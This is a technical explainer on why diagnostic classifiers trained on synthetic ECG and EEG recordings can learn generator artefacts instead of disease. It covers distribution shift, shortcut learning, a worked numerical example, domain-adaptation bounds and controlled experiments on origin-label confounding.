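# Why diagnostic classifiers trained on synthetic recordings fail on real patients, and how to detect it before use

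## How synthetic patient recordings are made and used

A synthetic recording is a signal that a computer program, called a generator, produces to resemble a measurement from a patient. Researchers use synthetic recordings to train diagnostic classifiers, which are programs that take in a recording and return a diagnosis or the probability of one. In training, the classifier receives many recordings with their diagnoses (the labels), and an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. A classifier trained on synthetic recordings can score almost perfectly on similar synthetic recordings and then do badly on recordings from patients. One possible cause is a generator artefact, a regularity in the synthetic recordings that comes from the generator, not from physiology or disease.

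### What the recordings measure

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a graph of voltage against time. Electrodes on the skin pick up the small electrical changes that accompany each heartbeat, and a healthy beat produces the same sequence of waves every time. The P wave comes first, as the atria (the heart's upper chambers) activate. The QRS complex follows, as activation spreads through the larger ventricles below. It is typically a sharp spike with a dip on either side, and in adults it normally lasts 80 to 100 milliseconds. The T wave comes last, while the ventricles recover electrically. A standard clinical recording runs for ten seconds and has 12 leads, each showing the heart from a different angle.

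Cardiologists read the shapes of the waves in an electrocardiogram, the intervals between them and the rhythm. In atrial fibrillation, the atria quiver instead of contracting together, so the P wave disappears. The missing P wave is a clinical feature, a property of the signal that reflects the patient's condition.

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Unlike the heartbeat, it has no repeating template. Doctors use it to stage sleep and to study seizures, and the useful information lies in the mix of frequencies, brief events and how the channels relate to one another. Eye movements, muscles and mains electricity all contaminate it. A heart-sound recording, or phonocardiogram, captures the first and second heart sounds, which accompany the closing of the valves, and sometimes a murmur, which can point to a structural fault.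 Bao, Kamavuako and Chatterjee (2026), in *Generative Modeling for Physiological Signals*, warn that a model that cleans up a heart-sound recording can remove the murmur along with the noise.

### Why anyone wants synthetic ones

Some diseases are rare in archives of patient recordings. PTB-XL, a large public collection from Germany, holds 21,799 ECGs, and Bao and colleagues count only 73 of atrial flutter (a fast, regular atrial rhythm) and 27 of supraventricular tachycardia among them. A generator can produce thousands of synthetic ECGs of either condition.

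Real recordings are also hard to label reliably. Two cardiologists may read the same trace differently, and in brain-computer experiments nobody can be sure that a volunteer imagined moving the left hand when told to. *Synthetic Data Generation for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists such uncertainty among the reasons good EEG data are scarce, along with expensive equipment, uncomfortable sessions and large differences between people. In a simulated recording, the disease is known because whoever ran the simulation specified it. *MedalCare-XL* (Gillette, Gsell and colleagues, 2022) provides 16,900 simulated ECGs labelled this way, covering healthy hearts and seven diseases in balanced numbers.

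Synthetic recordings are also made to protect patients' privacy. Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch (2017), in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*, wanted intensive-care data that researchers could share and publish without exposing anyone. They also examined whether a generator trained on patient data might itself expose some of those patients.

### Rule-based generators

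The simplest generators need no training on patient recordings, only a person's knowledge of what the trace should look like. Nonaka and Seita (2026), in *Boosting ECG Classification Performance by Pre-training with Synthesized Data*, build each heartbeat by adding up five bell-shaped curves, one per wave:

$$V(t)=\sum_{w} h_w \, e^{-(t-c_w)^2/(2s_w^2)}$$

Here $V(t)$ is the signal at time $t$, with time normalised to the beat, and the sum runs over the P, Q, R, S and T waves. Each wave $w$ has a height $h_w$, a position $c_w$ and a width $s_w$. The base settings for the R wave are a height of 1.5, a position of 0.345 and a width of 0.0075, which give a tall, thin spike. The P wave has a height of 0.3, a position of 0.2 and a width of 0.03, which give a low hump before the spike. At $t=0.345$ the R term reaches its maximum of 1.5, while the P term is almost zero because that time is nearly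 five widths from the P wave's centre.

The program draws the settings at random for each recording, varies them slightly from beat to beat, and joins the beats into a ten-second signal. It then adds random noise and a sine wave that imitates a drifting baseline. To produce atrial fibrillation, it removes the P wave, adds a repeating oscillation to the baseline, and shortens the cycle so that the beats come faster. It leaves the other waves unchanged. For premature ventricular beats, which start early and in the ventricles, it makes the P wave smaller and the QRS complex wider.

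The missing P wave in this recipe is a clinical feature of atrial fibrillation, but the exact shape of the oscillation is whatever the programmer chose. That shape nevertheless occurs in every synthetic case of atrial fibrillation and in no healthy recording. The recipe as described also has no step for irregular spacing between beats, a hallmark of the condition in patients.

Random settings can also produce unrealistic recordings. Nonaka and Seita deliberately keep the settings broad and accept that some waveforms will depart from normal physiology. If the program draws each wave's position independently, their published spreads put the P wave after the R spike in about one recording in six, an order that no normal heartbeat has.

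### Biophysical simulators

A biophysical simulator computes how electrical activation spreads through a three-dimensional model of the heart, and then the resulting voltage at each electrode on a model of the torso. To simulate a disease, researchers alter the heart model, and the simulator computes how the trace changes. Gillette and colleagues simulate a complete block of the left bundle branch (part of the heart's wiring) by removing the points at which activation enters the left ventricle, and an old infarct by making a patch of muscle electrically dead.

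Artefacts arise where separately simulated parts of a recording are joined. Gillette and colleagues modelled the atria and ventricles separately, so they had to rescale the QRS complex and T wave to suit the P wave and join the pieces with an S-shaped curve. They simulated one beat per recording and repeated it, so the beats differ only in the added noise and in the part between the QRS complex and the end of the T wave, which they stretched or shrank to fit a varying heart rate. The ventricles come from scans of 13 healthy people. Because anatomy accounts for most of the variation in wave shape, the team advises users to keep all recordings from one anatomy in either the training data or the test data. They also report that the T waves are too tall, that most intervals and wave heights span a narrower range than in patients, and that the recordings lack some kinds of real noise, such as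 large baseline wander.

The team computed skin voltages from atrial activity using one numerical method for healthy hearts and hearts with scarred atria, and another for hearts with an enlarged left atrium or blocked conduction between the atria. If the two methods produce even slightly different P waves, that difference correlates with the diagnosis.

### Learned generators

A learned generator is a neural network that engineers fit to patient recordings. In a generative adversarial network (GAN) there are two networks. The generator network $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into a signal. The discriminator $D$ receives a signal and outputs the probability that it is real. Training looks for

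$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

where $x$ is a real recording and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. Adjusting $D$ raises this quantity as the discriminator gets better at separating real from generated signals; adjusting $G$ lowers it as the generated signals get harder to separate.

When a diffusion model is trained, an algorithm adds noise to real recordings in many small steps, and a network learns to predict that noise. To generate a recording, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. A related method, flow matching, learns a continuous path from noise to data. *Signal or Noise?* (Shuai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared five families of learned generator on ECG, EEG and other sensor signals, and found flow matching to be the best all-round choice.

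Many GANs leave a regular pattern in their output because of how they build the signal. The generator network starts with a short list of numbers and lengthens it into a signal of thousands of points, often by transposed convolution, which inserts zeros between the numbers and slides a small learned filter along the result. The pattern appears where neighbouring positions of the filter overlap unevenly. It looks like a checkerboard in images and sounds like a faint pitched noise in audio. Donahue, McAuley and Puckette (2018) point out in *Adversarial Audio Synthesis* that the noise always has the same phase, so its peaks fall at the same moments in every generated clip. A discriminator can reject generated clips on that cue alone. To remove the cue, Donahue and colleagues randomly shifted the signal inside the discriminator. The ECG generator in *A Generative Adversarial Approach To ECG Synthesis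 And Denoising* (2020) follows their design and also uses transposed convolution.

Smooth interpolation between points avoids most of the ripple, but Panwar, Rad and colleagues (2019) found in *Modeling EEG data distribution with a Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Network* that it left their synthetic EEG with too little amplitude. They also describe lopsided values at the edges of a signal and whole signals shifted too high or too low.

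The content of synthetic recordings can also be faulty. *SimGANs* (2020), which builds knowledge from an ECG simulator into a GAN, shows a heartbeat generated without that knowledge. It has no T wave and is much smoother than a real heartbeat. GANs are also prone to mode collapse, where the generator keeps producing the same few kinds of signal.

Newer generators have a milder version of that last problem. In the comparison by Shuai and colleagues, individual synthetic EEG traces looked plausible, but together they covered too little of the variety in real EEG. *Let EEG Models Learn EEG* (2026) reports a slightly narrower spread in synthetic data than in real data at the higher frequencies. Too little variety is also a regularity, though it is harder to see in a single trace than a ripple is.

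### Three ways to train with them

A developer may train on synthetic recordings alone. Nothing in the training data then reveals where the generator departs from real patients.

More often, the developer adds synthetic recordings to real ones (augmentation) to enlarge a rare class. If nearly all the flutter cases in the training set are synthetic and nearly all the healthy recordings are real, whether a recording is synthetic helps to predict its diagnosis, a problem called origin-label confounding. Shuai and colleagues suggest that too much synthetic data "may amplify repeated patterns or generator artifacts".

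The remaining option is to train the classifier on synthetic recordings first (pre-training) and then on real ones (fine-tuning), which Nonaka and Seita call "Syn→Real". Because the real recordings come last, they can correct some of what the classifier learned from the synthetic ones.

### Four combinations of training and test data

Training data and test data can each be real or synthetic, which gives four experiments.

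| Experiment | Example |
|---|---|
| Train on real, test on real (TRTR) | Learn flutter from patients' ECGs, then diagnose other patients |
| Train on synthetic, test on real (TSTR) | Learn flutter from simulated ECGs, then diagnose patients |
| Train on real, test on synthetic (TRTS) | Learn flutter from patients' ECGs, then diagnose simulated ones |
| Train on synthetic, test on synthetic (TSTS) | Learn flutter from simulated ECGs, then diagnose further simulated ones |

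Hyland and colleagues proposed "train on synthetic, test on real" (TSTR) to evaluate learned generators. The developer splits the real data, fits the generator on one part, trains a classifier on labelled signals from the generator, and tests the classifier on the real data withheld from the generator. They also describe the reverse, "train on real, test on synthetic" (TRTS), but consider it less informative because it does not detect mode collapse, so a generator that produced one perfect flutter trace a thousand times would pass.

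A TSTR score should be compared with a TRTR score, because some diagnoses are hard even with good training data. *MarathonTS* (2026), a benchmark for synthetic time series, tests both classifiers on the same real data and compares their scores as a ratio, where 1 means that the synthetic data were as useful as the real data. The difference between the two scores is the synthetic-to-real gap, which measures how much performance on real recordings a developer loses by training on synthetic data. If the TRTR score is 0.95 and the TSTR score is 0.80, the gap is 0.15. A drop from TSTS to TSTR does not measure this gap, because the test set changes and so does its difficulty. *Reliable Generation of Privacy-preserving Synthetic Electronic Health Record Time Series* (2023) also uses the abbreviation TSRTR for training on synthetic and real records together and testing on real ones.

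### Three scores

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen ill case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUROC of 0.8 means that the classifier scores the ill case higher in 80% of such pairs. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

When a disease is rare, a classifier can have a high AUROC even though most of its alarms are false. Nonaka and Seita's test set for flutter has 12 recordings with flutter and 1,437 normal ones. A classifier that caught all 12 and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the normal recordings would have an AUROC of at least 0.95, but about 72 of its 84 alarms would be false.

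Precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly ill, shows this, as it is only 14 per cent here. Recall, the share of ill cases that the classifier flags, is 100 per cent. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the decision threshold changes. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of ill cases in the test set, which is only 0.008 in this example.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one chosen threshold:

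$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A classifier that flags 20 recordings, including 10 of the 12 flutter cases, has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.63. When a classifier moves from synthetic recordings to real ones, it may rank every flutter patient above every healthy person, for a perfect AUROC, and still have an F1 of zero because all its scores fall below a threshold of 0.5. A low F1 on patients can therefore mean either that the classifier fails to recognise the disease or only that its threshold is in the wrong place.

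## Theory: why a classifier may learn the generator and not the disease

When a classifier trained on synthetic recordings is used in the clinic, the data differ from its training data, which researchers call a distribution shift. Some shifts are harmless, and harmful ones can occur without an artefact, so the kind of shift matters.

### Forms of distribution shift

Let $x$ stand for a recording and $y$ for its diagnosis. The joint distribution $P(x,y)$ gives the probability of each combination of the two. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define a shift as any case in which

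$$P_{\text{train}}(x,y)\neq P_{\text{test}}(x,y)$$

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes, but the probability of each diagnosis given an input, $P(y\mid x)$, stays the same. Synthetic ECGs with too narrow a range of heart rates would be an example, provided that a given trace implied the same diagnosis in a real patient. In prior probability shift, the class frequencies, $P(y)$, change, but the distribution of recordings within each class, $P(x\mid y)$, stays the same. For example, half the training set may be flutter when flutter is rare in the clinic. In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes.

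Moreno-Torres and colleagues class medical diagnosis as a problem in which the label causes the features, since the disease produces the trace. For such problems they define concept shift as a change in $P(x\mid y)$. A generator artefact fits that definition because it makes synthetic flutter recordings differ from real ones, even though "flutter" means the same thing in both.

They also describe shifts in which $P(x\mid y)$ and $P(y)$ change together. They thought these shifts were rare, and so hard that "we currently consider them impossible to solve". Training on synthetic recordings routinely produces this combination. For example, the simulated ECGs of Gillette and colleagues have balanced classes and T waves that are too tall.

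### Four causes of a synthetic-to-real gap

The forms of shift describe the data, but a developer also needs to know what the classifier learned from the data. It helps to distinguish four causes of a gap between performance on synthetic recordings and performance on real patients.

An artefact may differ between the synthetic classes. For example, Nonaka and Seita's recipe for atrial fibrillation adds an oscillation to the signal. A classifier can score well on the synthetic data by detecting the exact shape of that oscillation, which patients' recordings do not contain.

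If all the training data are synthetic, an artefact common to all classes cannot help a classifier separate ill from healthy, but it can still cause errors on real recordings. These lack the artefact, so their scores may all move to one side of the threshold. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) models such an artefact in images, treating the features of a synthetic image as the ideal features plus an offset that comes from the generator and is the same for every class.

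Under origin-label confounding, where some classes have real examples and others synthetic ones, the same offset becomes a shortcut. The classifier in that paper learns new classes of image in stages, while a generator supplies images of the old classes, so only the newest classes have real examples. It tended to assign real images to those classes. *Synthetic Simplicity* (Raja Babu, Sathish and colleagues, 2024) treats origin as a hidden yes-or-no feature that correlates with the label in training. This kind of confounding predates synthetic data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia classifier that could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. It did badly on scans from new hospitals.

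Real recordings may also vary in ways that the generator never produces, such as large baseline wander or an unusual form of the disease. The classifier may then rely on the right clinical feature and still fail to detect it in such a recording. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) offers some evidence that generated examples can be too easy. Its classifiers, trained on real images, had higher recall on about 50 synthetic images per generator than on matched real ones. However, people had picked the synthetic images by hand, which may have favoured clear cases. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) lists both narrow coverage and artefacts as reasons why synthetic images can hurt. It also warns that a classifier may learn "source-specific signals", though narrow coverage can do harm without them.

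Finally, the threshold or the class balance may not suit the clinic. Suppose half the training recordings represent ill patients, and the classifier gives a patient a 90% probability of illness, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of the clinic's patients are ill, the odds before the test are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. The correct odds for this patient are therefore 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. When the recordings within each class are realistic, this calculation fully corrects the output.

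Class-dependent artefacts and origin-label confounding give a classifier shortcuts, which let it separate the classes without learning the disease. Missing variation or a misplaced threshold can make a classifier perform badly on patients even if it has learned the disease, so a drop in performance does not by itself show that it learned the generator.

### A worked example

Suppose that two numbers describe each recording, a clinical feature $c$ and an artefact $a$. In the synthetic data, half the cases are ill and half are healthy. Within each group, $c$ and $a$ are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The mean of $c$ is $+1$ in ill cases and $-1$ in healthy ones, while the mean of $a$ is $+3$ in ill cases and $-3$ in healthy ones.

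The most accurate rule compares how probable the recording is under each diagnosis. For a single feature $x$ with means $+m$ and $-m$ and unit variance, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is

$$\frac{(x+m)^2-(x-m)^2}{2}=2mx$$

The clinical feature therefore contributes $2c$ and the artefact $6a$. Because they are independent, the contributions add up to a score

$$s=2c+6a$$

and the rule diagnoses illness when $s$ is above zero.

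In ill synthetic cases, the score has a mean of $2\times1+6\times3=20$ and a variance of $2^2+6^2=40$, so its standard deviation is 6.32. The mean is $20/6.32=3.16$ standard deviations above the threshold, so the classifier labels 99.9% of these cases correctly. By symmetry, it labels the same share of healthy synthetic cases correctly.

In real patients, the clinical feature has the same distribution as before, but the artefact stays centred on its "healthy" value of $-3$ in everyone, still with unit variance. The three measures are then as follows, where $\Phi(k)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $k$.

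- Ill patients have a mean score of $2-18=-16$. Sensitivity, another name for recall, is $\Phi(-16/6.32)=\Phi(-2.53)$, or about 0.6%.
- Healthy people have a mean score of $-2-18=-20$. Specificity, the share of healthy people whom the rule clears, is $\Phi(20/6.32)$, still 99.9%.
- The two mean scores are 4 apart. The difference between a random ill score and a random healthy score has a variance of $40+40=80$, so AUROC is $\Phi(4/\sqrt{80})=\Phi(0.447)$, or about 0.67.

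A rule using only the clinical feature would have a sensitivity and specificity of $\Phi(1)$, both about 84%, and an AUROC of $\Phi(2/\sqrt2)$, about 0.92.

| Rule and data | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal rule on synthetic data | 99.9% | 99.9% | above 0.999 |
| Same rule on patients | 0.6% | 99.9% | 0.67 |
| Same rule on patients, threshold moved to −18 | 62% | 62% | 0.67 |
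| Clinical feature alone on patients | 84% | 84% | 0.92 |

Moving the threshold to $-18$, halfway between the two patient averages, recovers part of the loss. The rest remains because the rule weights the artefact, which is pure noise in patients, three times as heavily as the clinical feature.

That noise is also the only reason AUROC falls. If the artefact were exactly $-3$ in every patient, the score would be $2c-18$, which ranks patients in the same order as the clinical feature, so AUROC would be 0.92. The rule would still miss almost every ill patient, because it would flag only those with $c$ above 9. A good AUROC on real recordings therefore does not rule out a shortcut.

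Plain accuracy can be just as misleading. In a clinic where 1% of patients are ill, the rule with its original threshold would be right 98.9% of the time but would miss almost all the ill patients.

### The preference for simple cues

In the worked example, the artefact predicts the synthetic label better than the clinical feature does, so any effective learning algorithm would use the artefact. Neural networks can also rely on a less predictive cue if it is simpler.

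Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces that the best decision boundary needs. A feature that is high in one class and low in the other needs one piece, while a feature whose classes alternate in five bands needs four. They trained networks on data where one simple feature and many complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. They then shuffled features across the test cases to break their link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature lowered AUPRC from 1.0 to 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing when the classes are equal in size. Shuffling all the complex features changed nothing, even when there were 249 of them. Without the simple feature, the networks reached 100% accuracy, so they were capable of using the complex ones.

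In a harder case, the simple feature was noisy and could give at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature could give 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95%. Shah and colleagues found the same with images that joined a handwritten zero or one to a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard networks used only the digit.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a later thesis-length study of the same task, disputes the strongest interpretation of the photograph result.

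That 2026 analysis found that the leading components of trained networks do pick up the photographs. The two findings may be compatible, since a network can carry information about the vehicle internally even if its output doesn't depend on that information.

Explanations of the preference for the shortcut differ. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied a case close to the worked example, except that the feature playing the role of the clinical sign determined the label perfectly. The shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of training cases and was ten times larger in scale than that feature. Another 298 inputs were pure noise. A linear model classified all 1,000 training cases correctly but scored below 40% on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label 10% of the time.

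One explanation is that standard training moves towards the smallest weights that classify every training case correctly by a fixed margin. A shortcut feature with large values needs only a small weight, so the model relies on it and memorises the noise in the hundred or so cases that the shortcut misclassifies. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) argues that this cannot be the only cause, because shortcuts can dominate the output even when training controls the margin. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reviews another proposal, that simple solutions occupy far more of the space of possible networks, so even training methods that do not use gradients tend to find them.

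Whether more data would help depends on which cue predicts better. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it chose the rule $p$ with the lowest total cost

$$L(p)+N\,D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $N$ is the number of training cases and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. Setting the costs of a simple artefact rule and a complex clinical rule equal gives the amount of data at which the network should switch:

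$$N^*=\frac{L_{\text{clinical}}-L_{\text{artefact}}}{D_{\text{artefact}}-D_{\text{clinical}}}$$

If the clinical rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the artefact rule and saves 0.1 bit per recording, the classifier switches to it at 10,000 recordings. Generating more recordings won't cause the switch if the artefact predicts the synthetic label better than the clinical feature does, because the clinical rule then saves nothing.

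Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured handwritten digits, and the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. With enough training data, networks switched from using the digit's shape to using complicated watermarks that predicted the label only in the training environments. The theory therefore suggests that a classifier could learn a faint artefact from a very large synthetic data set even if it would not learn it from a small one.

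All this evidence comes from images and artificial features. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious features are usually the simple ones, but this may not hold for every artefact in an ECG.

### Why held-out synthetic data cannot expose a shortcut

Developers normally test a classifier on recordings held out of training. If those recordings come from the same generator as the training data, they contain the same artefact with the same link to the diagnosis. In the worked example, the artefact alone gives 99.87% accuracy on synthetic data and adding the clinical feature raises this to 99.92%, so a synthetic test would barely show whether the classifier uses the clinical feature.

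Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons in images where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. It did well on new images with the same arrangement but guessed when the positions changed. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all predicted the label, so no test with the original arrangement could reveal which one the network used. They add that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the image, could not have used position. The choice of network therefore affects which artefacts a classifier can use.

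*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) shows how much a classifier's scores on synthetic and real data can differ. It describes a classifier deliberately trained on correctly labelled synthetic images and wrongly labelled real ones. According to the paper, the classifier's failure on real images "would be invisible to any model selection process depending only on synthetic data".

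Holding out more data reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut no longer works on the held-out data. Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, examined classifiers that infer a viewer's emotion from real EEG. In the data sets they used, the video determines the emotion label. The usual test holds out people but not videos, so a classifier can succeed by recognising the video. When Xu and Plataniotis held out both, accuracy fell by 2 to 44 percentage points, after correcting for the drop the procedure produced with scrambled labels. Gillette and colleagues advise keeping some simulated anatomies for testing, but this has the same limit because the test recordings still come from the simulator used for training.

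### The independence condition

A nuisance is a property of the recording that should not affect the diagnosis, such as the strength of a generator artefact. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a classifier $f$ counterfactually invariant to a nuisance $Z$ if changing $Z$ and leaving all else fixed never changes the output:

$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))\quad\text{for all } z,z'$$

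Here $X(z)$ is the recording as it would have been with the nuisance at level $z$. Nobody can observe the same real recording with and without the artefact, so the definition is hard to check directly. Veitch and colleagues prove that, when the label causes the features, an invariant classifier must satisfy a condition on ordinary data:

$$f(X)\perp Z\mid Y$$

Among recordings with the same diagnosis, the classifier's output must be statistically independent of the nuisance. The diagnosis must be held fixed because, if the artefact is more common in ill cases, even a perfect classifier's output will correlate with it across the whole data set.

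The optimal rule in the worked example fails. Among ill synthetic cases, its score has a correlation of $6/\sqrt{40}$, or about 0.95, with the artefact. The correlation would be zero for a rule that used only the clinical feature.

A classifier can meet the condition without being invariant, because the condition constrains only the distribution of scores, while invariance requires each recording's score to stay the same. Suppose that adding the artefact changes one ill patient's score from 0.9 to 0.1 and another's from 0.1 to 0.9. If these two kinds of patient are equally common, the scores of ill patients have the same distribution with and without the artefact, even though it flips each of these patients' diagnoses. Veitch and colleagues also warn that the condition can mislead when the data lack some levels of the nuisance, or when an unrecorded factor influences both the nuisance and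 the signal.

If every synthetic recording labelled ill has an artefact at the same strength and no recording labelled healthy has it, the artefact never varies within a diagnosis, so the condition holds for every classifier, even one that detects only the artefact. A meaningful check needs recordings in which the artefact varies among cases with the same diagnosis. One way to make them is domain randomisation, which varies the generator's settings widely.

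Veitch and colleagues also prove that, among invariant classifiers, the one that performs best on the training data remains best after the link between nuisance and label changes. The proof assumes that the class frequencies and the causal relations in the data stay the same, so it does not cover a different class balance or a disease that the generator simulates wrongly.

### A bound on the error in patients

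Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on how badly a classifier can do when it moves from one kind of data to another. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of rules that the classifier could learn, such as all linear rules. For a rule $h$ in that set, let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ be its error rate on the source (here, synthetic recordings) and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ its error rate on the target (patients). Then

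$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T)+\lambda$$

A rule's error on patients is at most its error on synthetic recordings, plus half the divergence between the two kinds of data, plus a term $\lambda$. Any two rules in $\mathcal H$ disagree on some fraction of synthetic recordings and some fraction of real ones. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two fractions for any pair of rules. The term $\lambda$ is the lowest total error, synthetic plus real, that any single rule in $\mathcal H$ can achieve.

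The proof compares $h$ with the rule that achieves $\lambda$, called the joint rule here. On patients, $h$ can be wrong only where the joint rule is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on patients exceeds their disagreement rate on synthetic recordings by at most half the divergence. On synthetic recordings, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound. Estimating the divergence from a finite number of recordings adds another term, which shrinks as the number of recordings grows.

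A real-versus-synthetic test can estimate a closely related divergence without diagnostic labels. If the best classifier in $\mathcal H$ mistakes 10% of synthetic recordings for real and 10% of real ones for synthetic, this divergence is $2(1-0.1-0.1)=1.6$. With perfect separation it is 2. The bound includes half the divergence, so at that value it allows an error rate of 100% and guarantees nothing. A diagnostic classifier may still work well on patients, because the difference between real and synthetic recordings may not affect its diagnoses.

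The divergence also depends on which rules $\mathcal H$ contains. *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025) found that one method of comparison showed a clear gap between real and synthetic images, but that the features an ordinary image classifier extracted from them overlapped substantially.

The term $\lambda$ is harder to obtain because it requires real recordings with diagnoses. Ben-David and colleagues point out that when $\lambda$ is large, no rule in $\mathcal H$ does well on both kinds of data, so training on the source alone cannot be expected to work. Making synthetic recordings look more like real ones does not remove this problem. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that reducing the divergence can be insufficient when no rule has a low error on both.

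*Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) gives a related bound for adding generated images to real training images. The bound weighs the benefit of a larger training set against the harm from the discrepancy between generated and real images. Generators with a larger estimated discrepancy tended to help less on every data set but one. The paper uses the bound only to interpret such trends, not to predict whether accuracy will rise or fall.

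In the worked example, Ben-David and colleagues' bound is lower for the rule that does worse on patients. With equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, and with $\mathcal H$ as the set of all linear rules, half the divergence is about 0.50. $\lambda$ is at most 0.32, because the clinical feature alone is wrong 16% of the time on each kind of data. With $\lambda$ set to 0.32, the bound is 0.82 for the rule that relies on the artefact and 0.97 for the clinical feature alone, but their actual error rates on patients are 50% and 16%. The divergence and $\lambda$ are the same for every rule in $\mathcal H$, so the bounds differ only in the error on synthetic data, and relying on the artefact lowers that error.

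## Controlled experiments: when real or synthetic origin predicts the diagnosis

If origin predicts the label in training, a classifier that can tell real examples from synthetic ones should in theory use origin as a shortcut. Two groups tested this in 2024 by choosing how many real and synthetic examples to put in each class. Both used images, which are still the source of most of the direct evidence.

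### Varying the link between origin and label

Raja Babu and colleagues trained classifiers on two classes with $k$ images each and set the mixture with a parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{class 1: } \alpha k \text{ real} + (1-\alpha)k \text{ synthetic}$$
$$\text{class 2: } (1-\alpha)k \text{ real} + \alpha k \text{ synthetic}$$

A share $\alpha$ of the real images then belongs to class 1, and the same share of the synthetic images belongs to class 2. A classifier that detects only origin can label 90% of the training images correctly when $\alpha$ is 0.9, and all of them when $\alpha$ is 1. When $\alpha$ is 0.5, it does no better than guessing.

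The first task was to tell handwritten twos from fours, with 6,000 training images of each digit and a small convolutional network. The second was to tell ultrasound views of two heart chambers from views of all four, with 400 training images per view and a standard 18-layer network, ResNet-18. Diffusion models made the synthetic images for both tasks. The ultrasound test set had 100 real and 100 synthetic images of each view, so an image's origin did not predict its view.

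At $\alpha=1$, every two-chamber training image was real and every four-chamber image was synthetic. The table compares the results with those expected from two ideal classifiers.

| Test images | If the classifier uses only the view | If it uses only origin | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real two-chamber | correct | correct | high |
| Synthetic two-chamber | correct | wrong | near zero |
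| Real four-chamber | correct | wrong | near zero |
| Synthetic four-chamber | correct | correct | high |

Within each view, the classifier's answer depended on whether the image was real or synthetic, which is direct evidence of the shortcut. A classifier that had failed to learn the views, or one that called every image two-chamber, would have scored about 50% overall but would have treated real and synthetic images of the same view alike.

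At $\alpha=0$ the pattern reversed. Around $\alpha=0.5$, small changes in $\alpha$ made little difference to accuracy in any of the four groups. The digit results were similar, but accuracy fell more gradually as $\alpha$ moved away from 0.5. Raja Babu and colleagues suggest that the ultrasound task is harder, which makes the network more likely to rely on origin instead. That may be right, but the ultrasound classifier also had one-fifteenth as many training images, a different architecture and a different generator.

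### Generator traces in security labels

Wimmer, Söllinger and Uhl (2024), in *The Risk of Image Generator-Specific Traces in Synthetic Training Data*, studied stickers that companies attach to products to prove the products are genuine. Peeling off a sticker exposes a grid called the void pattern, and the classifier has to tell intact ("authentic") stickers from peeled ("void") ones. As in much medical data, one class was scarcer, with about 240,000 scans of authentic stickers and 20,000 of void ones in the real training set.

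The team used two generators, BicycleGAN (a GAN) and Palette (a diffusion model), and trained each one separately for each class. They then trained classifiers on real images, on synthetic images, or on real images of the void class combined with synthetic images of the authentic class. All the test images were real, about 27,000 authentic and 2,450 void. The figures below are averages over five training runs on images 128 pixels wide.

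| Authentic training images | Void training images | Real authentic scans classified correctly | Real void scans classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 99% | 84% |
| BicycleGAN | Real | 12% | 98% |
| Palette | Real | 42% | 96% |
| BicycleGAN | BicycleGAN | 99% | 69% |
| Palette | Palette | 88% | 73% |

When the training data mixed real and synthetic scans, the classifiers assigned most real scans to the void class, the only class with real examples in training. With BicycleGAN and larger images, they assigned nearly every real scan to that class.

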